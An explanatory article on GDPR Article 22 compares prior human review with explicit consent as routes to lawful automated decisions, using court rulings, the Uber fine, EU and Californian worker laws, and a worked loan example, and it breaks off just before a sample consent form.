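# Human review or explicit consent as the legal basis for automated decisions

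## What counts as an automated decision, and how the law permits one

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. For example, software can refuse a loan, close a delivery driver's account, or reject a job applicant whose form nobody at the company has read. Many data protection laws limit how far an organisation may automate significant decisions, which are those with legal or similarly serious effects, such as decisions on credit, work, housing or health care.

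An organisation can meet such a restriction in two main ways. It can use prior review, in which a person decides each case before the decision takes effect. Under some laws, it can instead ask the person affected for explicit consent, which is their free, specific, informed and expressly stated agreement that a machine may decide about them. Some legislators prefer a third arrangement, which permits automation from the start and guarantees people the right to challenge a decision afterwards. Much of the European argument over these positions concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

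### The restriction

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR calls this person the "data subject" and calls the organisation that makes the decision, and is legally responsible for it, the "controller". *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on one source, that source is automated data processing, and the effects are serious enough. If any condition is not met, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

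For this purpose, a decision settles something about a particular person. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) distinguishes it from the steps that prepare or support it. The sophistication of the software doesn't matter. According to the legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the simple if-then rules of a cash machine can produce a decision, but a door lock that compares a fingerprint with a stored one does not, because it evaluates nothing about the person.

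Credit scoring makes this boundary harder to draw. A credit agency calculates how likely someone is to repay, and a bank takes the score and refuses the loan. Lawyers long treated the score as preparation and the bank's refusal as the decision. But in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score is itself an automated decision where the bank draws on it to a determining degree. Critics have faulted the ruling for not defining "determining".

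Human review before a decision matters because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes "solely" to mean that no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. A case falls outside Article 22 if an employee weighs other factors before making the final decision, but not if the employee only signs off the machine's output (the next section explains how regulators tell the two apart). *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment, and that such systems appear to escape the prohibition.

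According to the commentary, the prevailing view in Germany is that refusing a loan has no legal effect, because it leaves the applicant's legal position unchanged. The effect can still be significant, and the automatic rejection of an online credit application is a standard example. The effects of personalised advertising and small price differences are usually not significant enough. But in 2018 the Italian authority applied the older version of the rule to a car-sharing service that calculated personal rates from its customers' habits. It fined the service €60,000, and Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the decision in 2021.

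The commentary adds that only adverse decisions count. If the machine grants everything the applicant asked for, Article 22 does not apply.

Because paragraph 1 speaks of a "right", lawyers have also disagreed about whether people must exercise that right or whether the paragraph prohibits automated decisions. If people must exercise it, an organisation may automate decisions until somebody objects. If the paragraph is a prohibition, the organisation may not automate them unless an exception applies. EU countries differed on this under the previous law. Belgium wrote a prohibition into its statute, while Sweden gave people a right to opt out. The European Data Protection Board interpreted the paragraph as a prohibition in 2018. According to the commentary, the practical reason is that an organisation could otherwise rely on people not knowing their right or not enforcing it. Barros Vale and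 Zanfir-Fortuna found that academics were still debating the point in 2022, but an organisation that follows the regulators will treat Article 22 as a prohibition.

### The three exceptions

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three cases.

An organisation may automate a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person affected. A lender would probably try this exception first, but its usefulness depends on whether the decision or its automation must be necessary. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* interprets "necessary" as indispensable and applies that test to the decision. A lender cannot grant a loan without deciding whether the applicant is creditworthy, so on this reading it may leave that decision to a model even though an employee could have made it. If the automation itself had to be indispensable, hardly any lender with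 employees would qualify. In the cases that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected, credit scoring can rest on the contract exception only if the score relies on relevant information.

EU or national law may also authorise an automated decision if it also lays down suitable safeguards. Germany has used this exception for certain insurance benefits. It also permits fully automated administrative acts, but only where an official would have no discretion, so a person must still assess hardship in a student grant case, for example.

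The third exception is explicit consent. The person has to agree specifically to full automation, and a general agreement that also covers partly automated decisions is not enough. It is harder to say whether an applicant who needs a loan can give this consent freely, and that question belongs with the case for consent.

None of these exceptions is enough to make the use of the data lawful. Article 6 of the GDPR separately requires a legal ground for any processing of personal data, so an organisation that automates these decisions needs both an Article 6 ground and an Article 22 exception. A lender whose employees review and decide every case does not need an exception, but it still needs an Article 6 ground to run the applicant's data through its model.

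### Safeguards and sensitive data

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In practice this means review on request, where a human reviews an automated decision after it was made because the person affected asked. *The European Union general data protection regulation* gives the example of an insurer that runs a telephone line where a customer can ask a human to reconsider the automated decision behind her contract. Where a statute authorises the decision, paragraph 3 does not apply, and the person has whatever safeguards that statute contains.

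The customer on the telephone is entitled to a serious review, but the decision stands if the reviewer considers the merits and reaches the same result. According to the commentary, she cannot waive these rights in advance, and the GDPR contains no general duty to give her reasons. However, in a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain in understandable terms which of a person's data it used and how, though it need not hand over the algorithm.

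Paragraph 4 sets a stricter rule for what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. An automated decision may rest on such data only if one of the three exceptions applies and a further condition is met. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the person must have given express consent, or the processing must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A private company therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone, and consent becomes much more important. Where sensitive and other data are inseparable, the commentary applies paragraph 4 to the whole set. This could easily affect a lender whose model reads bank statements, since a statement may show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union.

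### Where the rule came from, and where it may go

Article 22 descends from France's data protection act of 1978. According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, the act banned automated judicial, administrative and private decisions that assessed human behaviour by profiling a person, and gave people a right to know and challenge the computer's reasoning. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to write a similar rule into national law, but courts seldom used it. In one of the few rulings, from 1998, France's highest ordinary court declined to apply it to a criminal case in which investigators had used a computer to compare a physiotherapist's billing with that of colleagues. *The European Union general data protection regulation* quotes the verdict that Article 15 remained a "dead letter" and calls it plausible that its successor would fare no better.

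That forecast has not held up well. By April 2022, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna could draw on more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions, though many of them depended on other parts of the GDPR.

The Directive permitted automated decisions for contracts and under statutes, but it had no exception for consent. The GDPR added the consent exception to a rule that was by then nearly forty years old.

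The EU is revising the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Governments in the Council, which negotiates the law with the European Parliament, resisted this change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the change's removal from the Council's text. The Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (April 2026) confirms that the compromise keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its own in February. The present Article 22 remains in force in the meantime. The United Kingdom, which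 inherited the GDPR when it left the EU, has gone further and now permits most automated decisions by default, with safeguards, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains.

One change to Article 22 did survive in the Council's drafts. The draft mandate of June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes a recital, or explanatory paragraph, on the contract exception. Under it, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also have taken it, but should choose the least intrusive method if several automated ones would work equally well. This is the generous reading of "necessary", now in an official draft. A lender that could rely on it would have little reason to ask applicants for consent, unless it wanted to use sensitive data. Applicants could still request a review afterwards, but they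 would lose the chance to refuse automation beforehand.

### One applicant, two routes

Prior human review and explicit consent both satisfy Article 22. When an employee with the power to change the result examines each case before deciding it, the decision is not automated and the article does not apply. According to the commentary, the right to human intervention in paragraph 3 then has nothing to apply to, because a human has already reviewed the case. With explicit consent, the decision is still automated and the article applies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that relying on consent or contract triggers the paragraph 3 safeguards, so the person can ask a human to reconsider the decision afterwards.

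A hypothetical lender receives 2,000 loan applications a day. A model approves 1,400 and refuses 600. It gets 100 cases wrong, meaning that a careful loan officer with the whole file and enough time would have approved 60 of the refused applications and refused 40 of the approved ones. The lender employs four reviewers, who each work seven hours a day. Marta, a self-employed translator, is one of the 60 wrongly refused applicants. Her clients pay at irregular intervals, and the model scored the gaps in her income as a risk of default.

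Suppose first that the lender uses prior review. It doesn't ask Marta for permission, because its employee makes the decision. The model's refusal goes to a reviewer and has no effect on her application until the reviewer decides. If the reviewer sees a steady yearly income in her tax returns, she gets the loan and may never learn that the model had refused her. If the reviewer examines the file and agrees with the refusal, a human has made the decision. Marta can still complain under other parts of the GDPR, but Article 22 gives her no right to a second review.

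The quality of the first look depends on how much time the reviewers have. The four reviewers have 28 hours between them, or about 50 seconds for each of the 2,000 applications. If full approvals fall outside Article 22, only the 600 refusals need a human decision, and reviewers can spend 2 minutes and 48 seconds on each. However, no reviewer would then see the applications of the 40 people who received loans they should not have.

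Now suppose the lender relies on explicit consent. The application form asks Marta whether she agrees that a machine alone may decide. If she declines, the lender has to handle her application another way, which in practice means using an employee. If she agrees, the refusal takes effect within seconds, without any employee seeing her file. To contest it, she must learn that she can ask for a human review, request one, and explain about her clients and their payments. The 40 wrongly approved applicants are unlikely to request a review, so review on request will not find those errors either.

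The reviewers have far fewer files to read. If 30 of the 600 refused applicants ask for a review on a given day, reviewers can spend 56 minutes on each request. That is long enough to go through the invoices of a translator like Marta and call her, but only if she asks for a review.

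## The case for a human decision before each action

Prior review requires much more labour from the lender than review on request, and most of that labour goes into refusals that were right. A careful loan officer would also have refused 540 of the 600 applications that the model refuses each day. Supporters of prior review accept the extra labour. They include data protection authorities, trade unions and digital rights groups such as EDRi, which supports keeping Article 22 as a prohibition.

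### Why a human should decide first

Many supporters argue first from dignity. In 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 2.3 million members, sponsored a state bill against dismissal by software. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said in a statement that "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI" and called on the governor to "protect the dignity of work" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*). She made the same point to a television station, saying that "bosses should have souls" (SmarterArticles blog, *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026).

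In its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to identify what a machine lacks. It drew candidates such as empathy, conscience and experience from the academic literature and grouped them as "human discretion", but conceded that this was perhaps the question with the least clear answer. According to the authority's summary of the replies, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), respondents asked it to say more on the point and to explain why dignity matters here. The argument from dignity applies even if the machine never makes a mistake, since someone who holds it would still object to a worker being dismissed by software. But it depends on how the reviewer behaves, because a manager who glances at a screen for five seconds shows the worker hardly more respect than the software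 did.

A second argument is that a reviewer may have knowledge that the model lacks. In the Dutch draft, a fraud model flags a huge amount that a human would recognise as the result of a misplaced comma. Another system draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is officially protected. A third marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a real case. A company put cameras in its delivery vans to score its drivers' safety, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Some lost bonuses as a result.

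Marta's refusal is an error of the same kind, because her tax returns explain the gaps in her income. This part of the case is an empirical claim, and a later section examines whether reviewers catch such errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens itself warns that reviewers have their own biases, and adds that removing those biases can be a reason to use an algorithm.

Supporters also want a person to answer for the result. Someone who has lost a job can ask a manager why, and the manager has to answer. This is probably the weakest part of the case as usually made, because the person who answers may not be the person at fault. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that organisations could blame individual reviewers for broad design choices, and that the reviewers' presence would make the system look legitimate while making it harder to hold to account.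 The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this one protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as SmarterArticles quotes her. The Dutch authority responds that the reviewer should be able to explain and change the decision, while the organisation stays responsible for it.

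Finally, reviewing a decision before it takes effect can prevent harm. If software closes a driver's account on Friday evening and an employee reopens it on Monday, the driver has still lost the weekend's fares. If a reviewer reverses Marta's refusal a week later, she has lost time but may still get the loan. This argument is therefore strongest for decisions that take away something a person already lives on. Even in those cases, waiting for review can do harm, because an account that a thief has taken over also stays open until an employee gets to it.

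### What makes involvement meaningful

A person's presence alone doesn't secure these benefits, so the European regulators' 2018 guidelines require human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result does not count. Under the guidelines, organisations should also use the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires for such systems to record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

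The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens opened its consultation in March 2025 to fill in the considerable detail this leaves open, and it published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists the same four headings as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance.

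Under the first heading, reviewers need discretion to use information that the model did not have. If they lack it, the decision may still count as solely automated, according to the draft. Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, and the organisation has to train them.

The design of the screen can determine a reviewer's decision before they have considered the case. A risk score shown in red suggests guilt, and people tend to stick to the first figure they see. The draft's remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the model's output, and then to compare their decisions with it.

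The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declined to set a minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warned against daily quotas and targets. It also distinguished formal authority from practical authority. In one of its examples, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has ever shown the manager how to correct the system. In a real case from Poland, a handbook told staff at public employment offices that the system recorded every change they made, and staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment.

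Governance mostly means checking that human review works. An organisation can count how often reviewers reverse the model, and it can plant wrong outputs to see whether they notice. Marta's lender would need both. Its model refuses 600 applicants a day, 60 of them wrongly, so competent reviewers with enough time should reverse about one refusal in ten. If they reverse only five, something is wrong with the review. But even if they reverse 60, the lender can't tell whether they picked the right 60, so it also needs planted errors, where it already knows the correct answer.

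The Dutch guidance is advice, and the draft says in terms that it is not a checklist. California has written a shorter test into binding rules under its consumer privacy law. According to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*, the rules cover technology that "replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making", and businesses must start giving notice of it on 1 January 2027. A business stays outside them if a human reviewer meets three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis. (The opt-out and appeal that apply when a business fails the test come up in a later section.)

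A clerk who sees "risk 0.5" without knowing whether that is high would fail the knowledge test. An expert who reads only the score would fail the analysis test if the file contained other relevant information. The employees in Poland had formal authority, but whether they would pass the authority test depends on how seriously a regulator takes their fear of using it.

### When the score is already the decision

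These tests all assess the reviewer, but in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) the Court of Justice looked at how much the result depends on the machine's output.

A lender turned down an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

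The Wiesbaden court had observed that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice interpreted the word "decision" broadly to include calculating such a score. It was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could then ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty under the rules on automated decisions to disclose it. The Court therefore held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on its score.

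The ruling matters for prior review because a lender cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. The Dutch government restated the ruling in a letter to parliament, the Staten-Generaal, saying that a decision is automated if the outcome depends mainly on the score, even when a human makes the final decision.

The European and Californian approaches can give different results. Suppose a well-trained loan officer studies every file, has full authority, and agrees with a very accurate model 99 times in 100. The officer meets all three of California's conditions. A refused applicant could still argue under SCHUFA that the lender draws strongly on the score, with the high rate of agreement as the main evidence. The Court did not say how to distinguish a reviewer who follows the score from one who reaches the same answer independently. The lender's best defence would be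 files in which other evidence changed the result.

Dutch public bodies depend on this distinction because they use risk models to select people for checks. In its October advice on such models, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) required agencies to examine the risk of discrimination in advance and to reassess it periodically. The authority's main conclusion, as the Dutch government reported it to parliament, was that agencies need no special statute for automated selection as long as any consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement. For example, a model may select a tax return for checking, but an official has to decide what happens next.

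### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22, for the way it had closed drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the regulator, no human took part in the decisions to close the accounts.

Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings also led to temporary suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were suspended.

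The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which took their complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the decision summary in the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the first finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in both the fraud and ratings cases.

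Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, argued for prior review in a statement quoted by the trade publication PPC Land. "A computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences," she said, and "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

Uber disputes much of this. A spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to contest suspensions, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. But according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the company told a Dutch news site that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which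 suggests that it once did.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, and points out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them. But the count of 126 covers one year of a five-year period and one of the two grounds for deactivation. It leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the authority has not published a total. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

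Neither the EDPB's summary nor the CNIL's announcement mentions Article 22's exceptions for consent and contracts. The finding of a breach means that no exception protected Uber, but it doesn't show whether Uber tried to rely on one. The contract exception would have been the more natural choice, since a platform can argue that it must remove fraudulent drivers to perform its contracts. On the strict reading of "necessary", Uber would have had to show that the automation itself was indispensable. The amendment now before the EU's legislators would remove that requirement.

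Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has ruled on it yet. The company is also contesting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024 that arose from the same French complaint. Close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled or were being challenged, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land.

Even if the large fine survives, it leaves open how good a human reviewer must be. The authority found no reviewer, so it did not need to decide that. It would be harder to judge a company that has one employee review the same software's decisions, with ten seconds for each driver.

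### Laws that require a human whatever the worker agrees to

The GDPR lets an organisation choose between a human decision and an exception such as consent, but legislators have removed that choice for some decisions about work.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people who work through platforms such as Uber or a food delivery app, including the self-employed. Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. The article has no exception for workers who agree to automation. The directive's preamble rejects consent more generally as a basis for platforms to process these workers' data, on the grounds that workers often cannot refuse or withdraw consent without risking their position on the platform.

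The directive also deals with reviewers' fear of punishment, which the Dutch authority had found in Poland. People who oversee a platform's systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Uber's defence that its fraud suspensions were brief would not help under these rules, because Article 10 covers suspensions as well as permanent removal.

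Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 947 (the "No Robo Bosses Act"), on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader version the year before. In a message quoted by HR Dive, he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the new bill, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026).

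Under the law, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and an employer that relies "primarily" on one must first have a human corroborate the output. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it against the employee. If the employer does use the output, the employee receives a written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on such a system and that a human corroborated the result, along with a contact for more information.

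SB 947 would require someone to check a system's output before the employer acts on it, which goes further than giving supervisors the power to override it. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour board that the company's system generated productivity warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, as SmarterArticles recounts. Amazon replied to the resulting criticism that supervisors could override the process, but that power alone would not satisfy SB 947.

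How much the reviewer must check is less clear. In June 2026 the bill still required an "independent investigation" by the reviewer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version requires corroboration, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the reviewer may use either the data behind the output or other supporting information. The firm expects managers to consult personnel files, work product and witnesses. But a manager could read the "or" narrowly and check a productivity score only against the scanner log that produced it, which would catch an arithmetical error but would not reveal that the score was low because the employee had been at the dentist.

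The legislature also narrowed whom the law protects. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that "worker", which had included independent contractors, became "employee", and that "deactivation" disappeared from the list of decisions. California, where Uber has its headquarters, generally treats ride-hailing drivers as contractors, so they will mostly lack the protection that the directive gives drivers in Europe.

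Individual employees cannot waive their rights under SB 947, but a union can do so for its members through a collective agreement. The agreement must expressly waive the law, set pay and working conditions and, according to CDF Labor Law, protect workers from certain kinds of AI oversight. This exception makes sense if the objection to consent is that a single worker has no bargaining power. It is harder to reconcile with the argument from dignity, since a union's consent does not make being dismissed by software any more dignified.

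Enforcement is modest. A violation can cost an employer $500, and the state's labour commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, but employees cannot sue under the law themselves.

Both laws concern work that a person already has. Neither requires a human to decide who gets hired, so neither would help Marta. This fits the argument from timing, which is strongest when a decision cuts off an existing income.

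### The objection that a signature removes the safeguards

Critics of prior review argue that it can leave people worse off than open automation. Suppose Marta's lender tells its reviewers to approve one of the model's refusals every five seconds. If that counts as a human decision, the lender needs no consent, and Marta loses the safeguards of Article 22 and the explanation that the Court of Justice required in Dun & Bradstreet. If the lender had automated the decision openly, with her consent, she could have asked for a review, and the same employees would have had 56 minutes to do it.

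In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called cursory human review of automated decisions "quasi-automation" and warned that rules for purely automated decisions would not cover it, according to SmarterArticles. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness in Canada's parliament described reviewers who look at a case for three to five seconds and said that organisations use them to evade legal rules.

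The tests of meaningful involvement exist to address this objection. Under the European guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If the review is a sham, the decision is still automated and the prohibition still applies. The lender is then worse off than if it had automated openly, because it probably never asked for the consent that could have made the decision lawful. SCHUFA leads to the same result by treating the score itself as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

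In practice, Marta would first have to find out how carefully her file was reviewed. She sees a refusal with an employee's name on it, and she cannot tell whether that employee spent five seconds on her file or twenty minutes. The GDPR helps somewhat by making organisations responsible for showing that they comply. The Dutch regulator pressed the country's tax authority, the Belastingdienst, on this point. According to the Belastingdienst's response, the regulator was concerned that meaningful human involvement did not always follow an automated selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet prove that it did. But a regulator has to ask for that proof, and enforcement can be slow. The French drivers complained in 2020 about decisions with no reviewer at all, and the fine came six years later.

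Apart from data protection law, administrative law in many countries makes it harder for public bodies to rubber-stamp decisions, because it requires officials to establish the relevant facts first. In the Netherlands, the General Administrative Law Act requires an authority to gather the necessary information about the facts and the interests at stake. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to investigate the facts on their own initiative. Since 2017, it has also required authorities that use automated systems to take account of relevant facts that a person puts forward and that the automated procedure would not have picked up. An official who signs a model's output without looking into the case therefore risks having a court annul the decision, even if the signature was enough to take it outside Article 22. Citizens can challenge the decision by showing that the official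 missed something that mattered, without proving anything about how the software works.

A private lender or platform has no such general duty. The tests also don't help an applicant whose reviewer was competent and took the time but still got it wrong. Because that review was meaningful, Article 22 doesn't entitle the applicant to another. The Platform Work Directive avoids this result. A human must decide to close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

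## The case for letting people agree to full automation

The Platform Work Directive gives drivers and couriers a human decision whether they want one or not. Supporters of consent object that the person affected by a decision should choose whether a human or a machine makes it. The GDPR allows this choice in most areas, because explicit consent lifts the prohibition in Article 22.

### Why someone might choose the machine

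The argument from choice does not depend on machines being more accurate than people. The law mostly lets adults consent to risky surgery and sign contracts that may ruin them. A rule that requires a human decision for Marta's protection overrides her own view of what protects her. Such a rule is also harder to defend on grounds of dignity, since some people would find it more demeaning to explain their debts to a stranger than to have software add them up.

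The most obvious attraction of consent is speed, but the gain may be limited to refusals. If Article 22 covers only adverse decisions, as the German commentary holds, a lender can already approve applicants instantly without their consent. Faster refusals still have some value, because an applicant who is refused within seconds can try another lender the same afternoon.

A machine also treats identical files the same way, unlike people. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters. Its executives expected the premiums to differ by around 10 or 15%, but the median difference between two underwriters was 55%. An applicant may reasonably dislike having the result depend on who reviews the file. But consistency doesn't help Marta, since a consistent model makes the same mistake about every translator with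 irregular clients.

Others may choose an automated decision for privacy. A loan applicant may not want an employee to read her bank statements. The lender can't promise complete privacy, however, because its staff will probably see some files when they test the model, and will see hers if she asks for a review.

### What people choose in experiments

In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let people choose between a human and an algorithm as decider. More than 200 participants in Britain and Germany earned money in an online experiment, and the decider could then redistribute it between them. Over 60% preferred the algorithm. Fear of human bias did not explain this preference, though the researchers had expected it to. But participants rated the decisions made by humans more favourably.

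That result supports the case for consent because most participants wanted the machine, and a rule requiring human involvement would have overridden their preference. But their choices beforehand poorly predicted how satisfied they would be afterwards, which is a good reason to let people change their minds. The stakes were also small sums of money, so participants who disliked the outcome lost very little.

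In medicine, people have shown the opposite preference, for a human over a computer. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered 228 university students a free assessment of their stress levels. Some were told that a doctor would make the diagnosis, and others that a computer with the same record of accuracy would. Of those offered the doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered the computer. Further experiments traced the reluctance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unusual about the patient. Marta would have been right to believe that about her lender's model. Each student saw only one offer, though, so the experiment measured willingness to use a computer, not which option students would choose if offered both.

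The preference can also depend on what people know about the human alternative. In four studies with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore, Bigman, Yam, Marciano and colleagues (2021) asked who should decide which patients get scarce treatment during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants reminded of racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes were more willing to leave the decision to an algorithm.

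No single default would suit all of these people. That supports asking them, provided that the question is a fair one.

### What makes consent explicit

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent to automated decisions must also be explicit. The European Data Protection Board (2020) explains each element in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*.

Consent is free only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. A lender that turns away everyone who declines automation has not offered a choice. It can meet the test by offering an equivalent service that does not depend on the consent, but it can't point to a competitor that employs human loan officers. (Whether someone who badly needs the money can refuse freely even then is a question for a later section.)

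Consent must also be specific to one purpose. If Marta has to click a single button to allow both the automated decision and advertisements from the lender, she can't accept one without the other, and her consent is probably invalid for both. For her consent to be informed, she needs to know at least who the lender is, what it wants to do, which data it will use, that a machine will decide, and that she can withdraw her consent.

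Unambiguous consent requires a clear act. Silence does not count, and in the Planet49 case of 2019 the Court of Justice ruled out boxes that a website had already ticked. For explicit consent, the person must also state their agreement expressly. They can do this in a signed letter, or in an online form with "yes" and "no" boxes if the wording is right. The Board accepts "I, hereby, consent" but rejects "It is clear to me", because someone can understand what a company is about to do without agreeing to it.

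### What the person must be told

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. Article 15 gives people a right to the same information on request. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this covered, until the Court of Justice answered much of the question in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025.

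A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The Court held that an organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula or a description of every step is not, because most people couldn't use either.

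For Marta, such an explanation could state that the model would have approved her if the same yearly income had arrived in twelve equal payments, so she would know what to dispute. If the lender objects that this reveals a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the secret against her right to know.

The ruling concerned a request made after a refusal. A consent form comes earlier, when there is no result to explain, so it can only describe how the model generally works. But the same words appear in all three articles, so a lender would be unwise to assume that they require plain language after the decision but allow vague language before it. The European regulators' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions suggest telling loan applicants which kinds of information go into a credit score, where they come from and why they matter. The guidelines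 also recommend explaining consequences with concrete examples, such as an insurer's app that shows how dangerous driving raises the premium.

### A consent form for Marta's lender

The lender should ask for consent on a separate screen, after Marta has entered her details and before the model decides. The terms and conditions are the wrong place, because Article 7 of the GDPR requires a written request for consent to stand apart from other matters. The screen needs two buttons of equal size, and neither should be selected in advance. It could carry this text:

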